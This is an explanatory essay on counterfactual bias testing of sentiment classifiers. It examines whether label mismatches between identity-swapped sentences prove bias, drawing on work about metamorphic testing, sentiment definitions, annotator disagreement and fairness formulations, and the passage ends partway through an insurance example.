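# Label Mismatch as a Test of Bias in Sentiment Classification

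## The rule that a label mismatch shows bias, and what it assumes

A sentiment classifier is a program that sorts text by the opinion or feeling it expresses. One common way to test it for bias is to run it on two sentences that differ only in the word for the person, such as "This man made me feel angry" and "This woman made me feel angry". If the classifier labels one sentence negative and the other neutral, the tester counts the difference as evidence of gender bias.

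Research on sentiment classification took off around 2000, when the web began to supply large amounts of opinionated text (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020, *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg*). Businesses and governments use sentiment classification to follow what people think of products and policies. *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) adds two uses in which a skewed label could matter a good deal to one person, hiring platforms and mental health diagnostics.

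A classifier reaches its answer in two steps. It first converts the words into numbers and combines them, with weights it has learned from many labelled examples, into a single number called the score. In many systems the score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that the text is positive. A decision threshold then turns the score into a sentiment label, the category that the user sees. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, write the two-label case as

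y(x) = I[f(x) ≥ c]

where f(x) is the score of text x, c is the threshold, and I gives 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. A third label needs a second threshold. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, the paper that introduced a testing toolkit called CheckList, counted scores between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral for two of the models they tested.

Suppose a classifier with those thresholds gives the sentence about the man 0.31 and the sentence about the woman 0.35. The first is labeled negative and the second neutral, although the scores are close. If the scores were 0.05 and 0.30, both sentences would be labeled negative despite the much wider gap. Changing a name can also shift the scores of real models. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested a sentiment model with a scale from −1 to +1, and it gave "I hate Rihanna" −0.60 and "I hate Katy Perry" −0.10. Whether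 those two sentences get different labels depends on where the threshold is set.

A tester usually checks a label against a gold label, which is the label that a dataset treats as correct, usually taken from the votes of several annotators. The test with the man and the woman instead compares the classifier's two outputs with each other. "Man" and "woman" are identity terms, words that indicate a social group, and a name such as "Lakisha" can also indicate one. Two sentences meant to differ only in the group they mention form a counterfactual pair, because the second represents what the first would have been if it had mentioned another group. A label mismatch occurs when the classifier gives the two sentences different labels.

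### How testers state the rule

The fullest statement comes from software engineering. Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *BiasFinder*, split the content of a text x into its protected features p(x), such as the gender or country of origin of the person described, and everything else, n(x). On their definition a fair classifier f satisfies the following condition for every pair of texts:

n(x₁) = n(x₂) and p(x₁) ≠ p(x₂) → f(x₁) = f(x₂)

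The condition requires texts that differ only in a protected feature to get the same label. This is their version of counterfactual fairness, which requires that an output would stay the same if the person, or in text the group mentioned, were different. They call any pair that breaks the condition a "bias-uncovering test case", and the program applies that name without any further check.

BiasFinder also produces pairs in bulk. Earlier tests relied heavily on short handwritten templates, a method that *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of the field, finds in a large proportion of studies on language systems. The Equity Evaluation Corpus is the best-known set of this kind for sentiment. BiasFinder starts from real film reviews and tweets instead. It looks for a passage that refers to one person and replaces every word that refers to that person with a blank. Then it fills the blanks consistently,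 so that a review of a film in which Jake "enters a mine shaft" with "all his knowledge of the great outdoors" is paired with a version about Julia and all her knowledge. For gender, it uses the thirty most frequent American names for each sex.

Asyrofi and colleagues ran the results through five classifiers for film reviews and five for tweets. They recorded 42,349 gender mismatches in the reviews and 124,417 in the tweets. These totals count pairs, so a single odd label can add many mismatches. Suppose a review is tested with thirty male and thirty female names, and one male name gets the opposite label from the other 59. The program matches that name with each of the thirty female names and records thirty bias-uncovering test cases. The totals therefore give little idea of how many reviews the classifiers handled inconsistently.

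Kardkovács and colleagues, who use a large language model to write the sentence pairs, also say that a model that assigns different labels to the two sentences "is considered biased". In their measurements on fourteen classifiers, they also count a pair as failed when the two scores differ by more than 0.2. However, they warn against using their tool as the sole measure of bias.

Testers have applied the same comparison to general-purpose language models. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes making 21 demographic edits to each of 100 texts and checking whether each of three small models kept its label after the edit. The models answered in free text, so a script took the first occurrence of "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "mixed" as the label. The comparison treated "mixed" and "neutral" as equal. Counting them as different labels could have produced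 more mismatches from the same answers.

### Why the rule needs no gold labels

The rule is attractive because it can reveal errors without hand-labelled inputs. The natural way to test a sentiment classifier is to label every input by hand and count the disagreements, but Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that real confidence may require millions of inputs, and that hiring people to label them all is often not feasible. Suppose instead that the two sentences in a counterfactual pair should share a label, and the classifier calls one negative and the other neutral. At least one output must be wrong, because two correct outputs would match. The tester can conclude this without knowing which output is wrong or what the correct label is.

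Software testers call this metamorphic testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced it in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) for programs whose answers are hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. It returns a distance of 34 from point c to point a. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that no shorter route exists. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from a to c must also be 34. The tester therefore runs the program from a to c, and a different answer means the program has a fault.

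Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the general form:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Each test pairs an input relation with an output relation that must hold whenever the input relation does. In the shortest-route example, swapping the start and end points must leave the distance unchanged. In the bias test, changing only the group mentioned in a sentence must leave the label unchanged.

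Distance in the network is the same in both directions by definition, but it takes judgement to decide that two English sentences deserve the same label, or that an edit has left the rest of a sentence unchanged. Cho and colleagues measured how often tests that rely on such judgements raise false alarms. They ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three older language models, including GPT-4, with edits such as paraphrases, typos and added sentences. On average 18% of the tests failed, and on sentiment analysis 25% did. The researchers inspected a sample of the failures from all four of their tasks by hand and found that about 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that had changed the text too much or too little. Their catalogue of edits left out papers devoted only to fairness, so the 62% is not an estimate for tests that swap identity terms, but those swaps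 can also change more than intended.

Metamorphic tests also miss errors that a model makes on both the original text and the altered one. In 13% of the sentiment tests that Cho and colleagues ran, the model passed even though it mislabeled the original text. A classifier that labeled both angry sentences positive would also pass the bias test.

Some edits to a text should change its label. In *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, Karanam and Bhargav (2026) tested a small pretrained classifier by making two kinds of edit to about 200 short reviews. Edits of the first kind, such as typos, should leave the label unchanged, and the classifier kept its label after 98.5% of the typos. Edits of the second kind should reverse the label, as when "The movie was good" becomes "The movie was not good", but the classifier changed its label only 28.5% of the time.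 Someone has to decide beforehand which kind an edit is. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore separate "invariance tests", where the prediction should stay the same, from tests where it should move in a stated direction. Anyone who swaps "man" for "woman" and treats a mismatch as bias has assumed that the swap should not change the label.

### The rule as an argument

Spelled out, the step from a label mismatch to bias takes five premises:

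1. There is a fact about which label each of the two sentences should get.
2. The sentences are alike except for the group they mention.
3. The group mentioned makes no difference to the right label.
4. The group mentioned caused the mismatch.
5. A mismatch of this sort treats someone unfairly.

Together, the first three premises imply that the two sentences have the same correct label, so the classifier got at least one of them wrong. Metamorphic testing alone can show only that there is an error. Concluding that the error is about a group requires the causal premise, and concluding that it is an injustice requires the premise about unfairness. Kardkovács and colleagues define social bias as disparities in a model's performance across groups, or the misrepresentation or denigration of a group, which is much more than one pair of sentences with different labels. Each premise can fail, and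 the mismatch then no longer proves bias, though the classifier may still be biased.

A text may have no correct label, even when it is used to illustrate the method. Asyrofi and colleagues give an example of a gender pair in which the film review includes the words "what a piece of crap" and ends with "My score: 10". The review is hard to classify as positive or negative, whatever the sex of the character it discusses.

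The two sentences can also differ in more than the group they mention. BiasFinder swaps occupations as well as names, and in one review it changed an actor's role from "driver of the tour car" to "secretary of the tour car". Both versions praise the actor, so the correct label is probably the same. But no reviewer would write "secretary of the tour car", and the odd phrasing could change the classifier's prediction. Two native speakers rated the fluency of a sample of these occupation edits at an average of 1.77 out of 3.

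Sometimes the right label changes with the person. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the examples "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", which should get very different sentiment scores because the meaning depends on the name. A word for a group, like the name of an individual, can also affect a sentence's meaning. The researchers hold that trends over a whole corpus still indicate systematic bias, even where the assumption fails for single sentences.

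A label mismatch after a change of name may come from general instability, since some classifiers change their answers after many kinds of edit. In late 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues tested Microsoft's commercial sentiment service on tweets about airlines. It failed 2.4% of the tests that switched people's names and 5.6% of those that swapped two neighbouring letters, as in a typo. Google's service failed more often on names (15.1%) than on typos (10.2%). Asyrofi and colleagues concede that some of their bias-uncovering test cases may be plain errors.

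A label mismatch may also harm no one. If a classifier labels a film review positive when it is about a character named Jake and negative when the character is named Julia, one label is wrong and gender may well be the reason, but Julia is fictional and can't be harmed. The same mismatch in a reference letter that a hiring platform scores could harm a real applicant.

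## What a sentiment label records and why annotators disagree

Inferring bias from a label mismatch assumes that each sentence has a correct label. "I love this phone" clearly has one. For many other sentences, the correct label depends on what the label is meant to record, and people who agree on that can still read the same words differently.

### Five things a label can record

Researchers often ask annotators only whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. In PhiTag's *Sentiment Analysis*, a task on an annotation platform, annotators rate the "emotional sentiment" of a text with one of those three words, or enter a dash if they cannot decide. *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation* (Mohammad, 2016) says this kind of question works well for simple expressions of feeling but leaves annotators unsure about a sentence like "The war has created millions of refugees". Two annotators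 who understand that sentence in the same way may still label it differently, one choosing negative because the event is terrible and the other neutral because the writer expresses no feeling about it.

A sentiment label can record at least five different things: what the writer feels, what a person described in the text feels, how a reader reacts, what attitude the text expresses toward some target, or how good the reported event is. In Mohammad's example "Yay! France beat Germany 3–1", the writer is happy, a German reader may not be, and whether the event is good depends on which side one takes. A politician who tweets gleefully about a rival's old misdeeds is in a good mood but has a low opinion of the rival. The opinion in a text may also belong to someone other than the writer. In "John dislikes the camera of iPhone 7", an example from Poria and colleagues, the negative opinion of the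 camera is John's, and the writer may like the camera.

The table below applies the five definitions to two sentences. One is "My daughter feels devastated", which the Equity Evaluation Corpus pairs with "My son feels devastated". *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced this corpus to test for bias. In the table's other sentence, X stands for any identity term.

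| What the label records | "My daughter feels devastated" | "Being X makes life really hard" |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's feeling | Negative if we infer that the parent is upset too, otherwise unknown | Negative if the writer is X and is complaining, unknown if the writer is describing other people |
| The feeling of the person described | Negative, stated outright | Negative by implication |
| The reader's reaction | Varies, often sympathy | Varies: sympathy, recognition, disbelief |
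| The attitude to a target | Neutral, since the writer gives no opinion of the daughter | Neutral toward people who are X, negative toward whatever makes their lives hard |
| How good the event is | Negative | Negative |

Suppose a classifier labels the sentence about the daughter negative and the one about the son neutral. Which label is wrong, if either, depends on what the label records. If it records the child's feeling, "neutral" is wrong because the son is distressed. If it records the writer's attitude to the child, "negative" is wrong because the sentence doesn't criticize the daughter. If it records the writer's own feeling, either label is defensible for either sentence, and the classifier is only inconsistent. If it records how readers react, there may be no error, since one sentence may move readers more than the other.

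The verdict is even less stable for "Being X makes life really hard". If the label records how good the reported situation is, the versions with "gay" and "straight" both describe hardship and should both be negative. If it records the writer's feeling, an annotator has to guess who is writing and whether they mean it. Many readers would take the version with "gay" as a sincere complaint and the version with "straight" as a joke. Mohammad treats sarcasm as a hard case because a person who mocks something can be enjoying it, so different labels for the two versions could both be right. If the label records an attitude, it depends on the target, which is often unclear. In "Glad to see Hillary's lies being exposed", another of Mohammad's examples, the target could be Hillary Clinton, the lies, or their exposure.

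Some labels depend on the identity term. *Advancing Minority Stress Detection with Transformers* (2025) includes a text that closely resembles the sentence about a hard life. Its writer expects that being a lesbian will make everything they want "extremely hard to get". The correct label is "minority stress", the strain of belonging to a stigmatized group. That label would not fit if the writer had complained about being straight.

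A single sentence can have two opposite labels in the same dataset. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2024) describes a template by Sheng and colleagues that begins with a person who "was a pimp" and ends with "her friend was happy". Sheng and colleagues labeled the beginning negative for "regard", meaning how a text presents a group socially, and the end positive for sentiment. Whether a classifier labeled that sentence correctly therefore depends on whether the question is about regard or sentiment.

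### How researchers define sentiment

Few researchers say which definition of sentiment they are using. Venkit, Srinath and colleagues (2023), in *The Sentiment Problem*, read 189 peer-reviewed papers on sentiment analysis and found that fewer than 5% explicitly define sentiment. Of the 60 papers about applications in fields such as medicine, government and finance, 31 explained their general approach to sentiment analysis, but only 2 defined sentiment. Among 62 models and datasets, 18 came with an explanation of the general approach and 2 with a definition.

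Papers that do define sentiment have defined it differently over time. Venkit and colleagues recount that early researchers worked on product and film reviews, and that a 2002 paper described sentiment as the "overall opinion towards the subject matter". By 2009, researchers who labeled tweets had widened this to "a personal positive or negative feeling or opinion". A 2011 definition covered the emotional tendency of an event, as judged by common sense. "Sentiment" has therefore meant the attitude to a target, the writer's feeling and the quality of an event.

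These differences in definition caused few problems for reviews. Someone who hated a film usually feels annoyed, criticizes the film and reports a bad evening, so most of the definitions lead to the same label. They lead to different labels when a classifier has to handle sentences about people. Venkit and colleagues tested TextBlob, a widely available sentiment tool, on such sentences. It scored "I am a tall person" at 0.00, "I am a black person" at −0.16 and "I am a blind person" at −0.50. They remark that it is hard to say what a negative score means here. The writer of "I am a blind person" expresses no unhappiness and criticizes no one, so the score is wrong on most definitions. It is defensible only if the label records how fortunate the reported fact is and blindness is a misfortune, and no similar argument could justify the score for "black".

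Even a stated definition may not fit the test sentences. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used their corpus to test systems from a competition whose organizers had asked for a score representing "the mental state of the tweeter". That definition suits "This woman made me feel angry", but it is an awkward fit for "My daughter feels devastated", which describes somebody else, and more so for "I made her feel angry", whose writer could be sorry or pleased. The corpus has no gold labels, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad checked only whether a system gave both sentences in a pair the same score.

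That partly defends the rule. A tester need not know which definition is correct if every reasonable one gives both sentences the same label. Nearly every definition does so for the daughter and the son, except one based on readers' reactions. A mismatch on that pair would then count against the classifier even though nobody had settled what its labels mean. The defence fails for "Being gay makes life really hard" and "Being straight makes life really hard", because whether their labels should match depends on the definition.

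Mohammad proposes two ways to make the question clearer. One is a short questionnaire about the kind of language the speaker is using. Annotators can choose positive language, negative language, sarcasm or mockery, a mixture of positive and negative, or neither. They must set aside their own views and pick the answer they think most people would give. "Evolution makes no sense" therefore counts as negative language whatever the annotator believes about evolution, and the sentence about France counts as positive because of "Yay!". The refugee sentence is still difficult because the questionnaire puts the speaker's mood, opinions and descriptions of events into one category.

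The longer questionnaire asks separately about the speaker's emotional state, the main target of opinion, the speaker's attitude to that target, and how most people feel about the target. An annotator can then record that "The war has displaced millions" names something most people think is bad, without claiming to know the writer's mood. Mohammad concedes that crowdworkers may find the distinctions too fine. Neither questionnaire asks directly how a person described in the text feels, although the most natural reading of "My daughter feels devastated" is that it describes the daughter's feelings.

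Language models also have trouble with neutral reports. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) gave five models, all now several generations old, 7,323 tweets that annotators had labeled neutral. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators most often, but it still labeled 62.5% of the tweets positive or negative. GPT-3.5 labeled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" negative, with the explanation that the writer was not looking forward to the working week. The researchers attribute the mismatches to associations the models have learned between certain words and feelings.

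Different definitions of "neutral" may account for part of the gap. The same study includes RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on labels from the tweet dataset, which gave a different label to 27.3% of the tweets that annotators had labeled neutral. On a second dataset, labeled by different annotators, that figure rose to 57.2%. The rise could be due to unfamiliar language in the second dataset or to the two groups of annotators defining "neutral" differently.

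### Ambiguity, carelessness and real differences

Annotators disagree even when they have the same instructions. Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Sentiment Analysis*, had five people label each of 7,026 tweets as objective, positive, negative or complicated. All five agreed on 34.4% of the tweets, exactly four on 29.7% and exactly three on 28.0%. On the remaining 7.9%, no label got three votes. In one of these tweets, the writer missed their family's cooking. Two annotators labeled it positive, two negative and one objective, and it is hard to call any of them wrong, since the tweet conveys both fondness and longing.

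Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, distinguishes "human label variation" from errors. Errors are slips, such as those caused by inattention. Human label variation is the difference that remains when annotators give their best judgement, because the text is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, several answers are correct, or people see the matter differently. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all be correct.

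Carelessness explains only some of the split votes on the tweets. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues admitted only people who answered at least eight of ten test questions correctly, and kept their work only if they also got 80% of the hidden test questions right. Careless mistakes should also fall about equally on all kinds of tweet, but the annotators disagreed most on tweets with some feeling to interpret. Objective tweets made up 78% of the unanimous cases but only half of those decided by three votes to two.

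One way to tell a mistake from a real disagreement is to ask annotators for their reasons. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one statement follows from another and explained each label they chose. The annotators then judged whether each explanation, together with its label, was valid. A label is probably a mistake if even the annotator who chose it later rejects it. If colleagues who chose differently accept it, the text probably allows both readings.

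Annotators rarely mark a text as ambiguous, even when they have the option. "Complicated" won a majority on 62 of the 7,026 tweets. The only tweet that all five annotators labeled complicated came from someone who found an iPhone too big and awkward but liked it anyway. Mixed feelings like these are easier to notice than ambiguity, because two people can read an ambiguous text in opposite ways and each find it clear.

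Many published datasets don't show this disagreement. STS-Gold's creators had three people label each of 3,000 tweets and discarded the 794 on which the three were not unanimous. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues object that a classifier in real use has to label such texts too, without any advance information about which ones people would dispute. Other dataset creators keep disputed texts and average the votes. In a 2017 competition, two votes for "strongly negative", two for "strongly positive" and one for "neutral" would have produced a gold label of neutral, although only one of the five annotators had chosen it.

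### Two panels and one sentence

A short calculation shows how much a gold label can owe to chance. Suppose 60% of the people who might serve as annotators would call a sentence positive, and the other 40% would call it negative. A researcher picks five of them at random and takes the majority vote. The probability of at least three positive votes is

P = 10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.683

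Now a second researcher shows the same sentence to five other people. The two panels produce different gold labels with probability 2 × 0.683 × 0.317, or about 43%. If 90% of people would call the sentence positive, P rises to 0.991 and the panels differ only 1.7% of the time.

Adding annotators makes majority labels more consistent, but only slowly. If 60% of people agree on a sentence's label, the majority labels from two panels of 25 still differ 26% of the time, and panels of about 100 are needed to reduce that to 4%. A researcher also can't easily tell from five votes whether people broadly agree about a sentence, because one that 90% of people find positive will still split a panel three to two about 7% of the time.

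Suppose separate panels label the two sentences of a counterfactual pair, and the identity term doesn't affect anyone's judgment. If opinion splits 60 to 40 on both sentences, the gold labels will mismatch 43% of the time. Under the rule, a tester would have to call these impartial annotators biased.

The 43% calculation shows that a mismatch between sentiment labels, unlike one in the shortest-route example, does not necessarily prove an error. When a classifier labels one of two evenly disputed sentences positive and the other negative, an impartial panel could easily have chosen either label for either sentence. The classifier has been inconsistent, which may be worth investigating, but there is no single correct label that it missed. The 43% is not the rate at which the rule raises false alarms about classifiers, because an ordinary classifier does not draw a new panel for each sentence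 and gives the same text the same label every time.

### Who the annotators are

Some of the variation in labels is related to annotators' social groups, which the calculation ignores by treating annotators as interchangeable draws from one population. The most direct evidence on sentiment comes from Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*. Using a sentiment dataset with 14,071 texts and 1,481 annotators, they measured each annotator's agreement with the majority label by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. About a third of the annotators agreed very poorly with the majority. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Annotators' gender and political affiliation made no significant difference.

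So the majority labels in that dataset represent Black annotators' judgements slightly less well. But the gap of 0.05 is small compared with the spread inside each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. Two White annotators picked at random would usually differ by far more than the two group averages do. Each text also had only about four labels, so the majority vote was unsteady, and that alone would produce some low scores.

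Small shifts in labels can change how accurate a classifier appears. In *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, Ding, You and colleagues (2022) asked more than 1,000 people to rate the sentiment of 500 short clips of people talking on YouTube. Some annotators got the whole clip and others only the sound, the picture or the words. Ratings varied with the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity and education, even when they saw only the text. When the researchers scored existing classifiers against the ratings of different groups, accuracy changed by as much as 4.9 percentage points, although the classifiers' outputs stayed the same. At the time, most new papers claimed smaller improvements over earlier work.

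Results on related tasks are similar. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited 1,484 annotators whose mix of sex, age and race matched that of the US population. Black annotators rated messages 0.19 points higher for politeness than Asian annotators did, and women rated them 0.04 points lower than men. Differences of that size can move a borderline message into another category but will rarely turn a rude message into a polite one.

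Labels usually depend more on the text than on the reader. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) finds that a tweet's content affects whether it is labeled sexist more than the annotator's demographics do. Men and women did not differ significantly in their labels, but some other demographic differences were large. The odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator.

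Annotators' beliefs can affect their labels, as can their identities. Sap and colleagues (2022) found that annotators' identities and attitudes were strongly related to their ratings of toxicity, or whether a text is rude or abusive. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) reports this result and also describes the annotators behind SBIC, a dataset of posts rated for offensiveness. They were 82% White and 4% Black, and 63% were liberal and 20% conservative. Political views can easily affect toxicity ratings because calling a post toxic is a judgment about what people may acceptably write, but political affiliation had no significant effect in the sentiment dataset. In both tasks, though, when labels are decided by vote and a group supplies 4% of the annotators, the others will nearly always outvote it on the texts it reads differently.

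### Learning from the whole distribution

Researchers can avoid some of these problems if they keep all the votes. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that when annotators disagree for good reasons, the distribution of their labels is itself the correct answer and a majority vote throws part of it away. During training, a classifier adjusts its weights to reduce a penalty, commonly the cross-entropy

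H(p, q) = −Σ p_c log q_c

where p_c is the target share for label c and q_c is the probability that the classifier gives it. If 60% of annotators chose positive, majority-vote training sets the target for "positive" to 1 and pushes the classifier toward complete certainty. Training on the distribution sets the target to 0.6, and the penalty is lowest when the classifier's probability is also 0.6.

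Singh and colleagues compared the two methods on judgements of politeness, judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, and hard-to-recognize images. Training on distributions brought the classifiers' outputs 32% closer to the annotators' votes on average. Accuracy against the majority label stayed the same on two datasets and rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the other. The classifiers were also more likely to be uncertain about the items that divided people. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that, for images of handwritten digits, training on distributions helped much more on ambiguous digits than on ordinary, legible ones. On the ambiguous set, it added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy beyond the gain from correcting wrong labels.

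Scoring has to change too, because plain accuracy gives a classifier full credit for false certainty. The Learning With Disagreements competition, which Leonardelli and colleagues ran for the third time in 2025, instead measures the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of annotators' labels. For labels with no order, such as ironic and not ironic, it adds up the absolute differences between each label's predicted and actual shares. If annotators split 60 to 40, a system that predicts 60 to 40 gets a distance of 0, and one that predicts 100 to 0 gets 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, although both favor the majority label. For ordered scales, the competition measures how far the predicted votes would have to move to match the real ones. On a scale from negative through neutral to positive, predicting positive for a negative vote would then add twice as much distance as predicting neutral.

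In a separate task, the competitors had to predict how each annotator would label a text. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, showed a language model examples of an annotator's earlier labels, had it predict that person's next ones, and combined the predictions into a distribution. They came second overall, and the other two teams in the top three also built their distributions from individual predictions. The winning team found that such examples helped a great deal, while demographic details hardly mattered. This fits the sentiment data, where people differed more within demographic groups than between them.

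The methods still need improvement. On irony, the best system mispredicted 28.9% of individual labels, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent label. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so Leonardelli and colleagues could not tell how well the systems would predict the labels of new annotators. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference rather than sentiment, though irony and sarcasm labels, at least, depend on guessing what a writer means, as sentiment labels do.

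Label distributions would make the premise about correct labels easier to defend. It is more plausible that a stated population, using a stated definition, would divide over a disputed sentence in some proportion than that the sentence has one correct label. A tester could then check whether a classifier predicts the same proportion for both sentences of a pair, instead of comparing labels that can flip when the scores barely move. Users who need a single label would still get one.

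### When the annotators are prejudiced

Keeping all the votes does not help if the annotators are prejudiced. Suppose they take a daughter's distress more seriously than a son's, so that the gold label is negative for the "devastated" sentence about the daughter and neutral for the one about the son. A classifier that copies these labels scores 100% on the pair, while one that labels both sentences negative scores 50%. Citing the first classifier's agreement with the gold labels as evidence that it is fair is circular, because the labels contain the same prejudice. The example is plausible. Ding and colleagues cite a finding by the psychologist Plant and colleagues that people typically rate women as sadder than men.

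Hiring more annotators does not solve this either, because a majority vote cancels out mistakes that people make independently but preserves those they share. Suppose 60% of unprejudiced people would call each sentence in a pair positive, but prejudice lowers the share to 45% for one of them. With panels of five, the gold labels mismatch 53% of the time, compared with 43% without the prejudice. With panels of 101, they mismatch about 83% of the time, compared with about 4% without it. The larger panels make the prejudice much easier to detect, but they also make the gold labels reflect it far more reliably. A classifier trained on the full distribution of annotators' labels would also reproduce the prejudice, since it would learn the lowered 45% share.

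The label mismatch rule needs no gold labels, so it can expose a prejudice that the classifier shares with its annotators. But in such a case the tester has to disagree with the annotators and hold that the two sentences deserve the same label, and who has the authority to decide that is a separate question.

Annotators may also be right to label two sentences differently when only the identity term changes, because people use identity terms in different ways. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), which is about toxicity, gives the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People often use "gay" as an insult online and do not use "straight" that way, so annotators who rate only the first as toxic are responding to a real difference in usage. The same holds for sentiment, since "That's so gay" is usually a complaint about something. A classifier that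 had to treat the two alike could overlook insults against gay people. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* links Black annotators' higher rate of "sexist" labels to their experience of discrimination. If that is correct, they are noticing something in the tweets that other annotators miss, and a majority vote discards it.

Whether a gap in ratings reflects meaning or prejudice depends partly on what the label is defined to record. If it records the feelings of the person described, the gap is hard to explain as a difference in meaning, because the sentences about the daughter and the son state the same feeling in the same words. If it records how readers react, the gap is accurate whatever its cause, since prejudiced reactions count too. A classifier could then predict a prejudiced public's reactions perfectly and still be a bad basis for any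 decision about the people in the text.

Annotators may rate "Being gay makes life really hard" more negatively than the same sentence with "straight" because they know the hardship is real, or because they think badly of gay people. The votes alone cannot show which reason applies. Asking annotators to explain their labels would provide some evidence, although people do not always know their reasons or admit to them.

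## When two sentences differ only in the group they mention

One pair in Kardkovács and colleagues' test set is about a student who paints. In one sentence the student is blind and makes "tactile" paintings, and in the other the student is autistic and makes "vibrant" ones. More than one of the classifiers they tested treated the two sentences differently. The difference may have come from the disability mentioned, but it may also have come from the adjectives, because "vibrant" is a compliment and "tactile" isn't.

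The label mismatch rule assumes that the two sentences are alike except for the group they mention. Their words also differ, so someone has to decide which differences matter. People usually start from two definitions of fairness, both of which leave that decision to the person applying them.

### Individual fairness needs a measure of similarity

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wanted to prevent discrimination in decisions such as which credit cards a company shows to which visitors to its website. Their principle, individual fairness, is that a classifier should treat two people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. As a formula:

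D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the classifier gives x each possible outcome, and D is the distance between two such sets. The term d(x, y) measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision. The distance between M(x) and M(y) may be no greater than d(x, y).

The same formula works for sentences. Suppose a classifier gives a sentence about a man a 31% probability of being positive and the matching sentence about a woman 35%. One distance D that Dwork and colleagues consider is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which here is ½(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.04. The classifier meets the condition if d is 0.1 for this pair, but not if d is 0. Comparing labels alone is cruder because it treats each label as a certain outcome, so D is 0 when the labels match and 1 when they don't. Every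 mismatch then breaks the condition unless d is 1, its maximum.

How strict the test is depends on d. If d is large for every pair, any classifier passes, and if d is 0 for every pair, only a classifier that gives every input the same output passes. Dwork and colleagues call justifying this measure one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. They want it to be public and open to revision, and they imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it. They think machine learning could supply part of the measure for people within one group, but every counterfactual pair compares across groups, and they think those comparisons may need human insight.

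The measure can reflect moral judgments as well as facts. Dwork and colleagues describe a form of affirmative action that treats the strongest applicants from a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest from the general population, even though their test scores differ, because the scores may not capture potential that had no chance to develop. People who agree about every score could therefore disagree about d. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds that in most applications, even writing down a suitable measure could be "completely infeasible".

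Testing a classifier with counterfactual pairs is easier, because the test requires a value of d only for the pairs it uses. The rule sets that value to zero. Zero is easy to defend for "This man made me feel angry" and "This woman made me feel angry". It is wrong for the sentences about the blind painter and the autistic painter, whatever one thinks about disability, because one sentence contains more praise than the other.

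### Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare a person with the same person in an imagined world, instead of with somebody else. A prediction is fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the group, X is everything else on record about the person, U is the person's unobserved background, and Ŷ is the prediction. The notation A←a′ means "set the group to a′". To work out the right-hand side, the modeller infers U from what is on record, changes the group, and recalculates everything that depends on the group, including the prediction.

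One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one group prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose a driver's preference for red cars is X = A + U, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others. A member with an aggressiveness of 2 then has X = 3. If the same driver were not a member, aggressiveness would still be 2, but X would be 2.

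An insurer that bases its price on X would charge this driver less in the imagined world, so its price is unfair. An insurer that uses X − A bases its price on aggressiveness alone and charges the same in both worlds, so its price is fair. Suppose a tester instead changes only the group on the driver's record and leaves X at 3. The unfair insurer passes this test because its input hasn't changed, and the fair insurer fails because X − A rises from 2 to 3.

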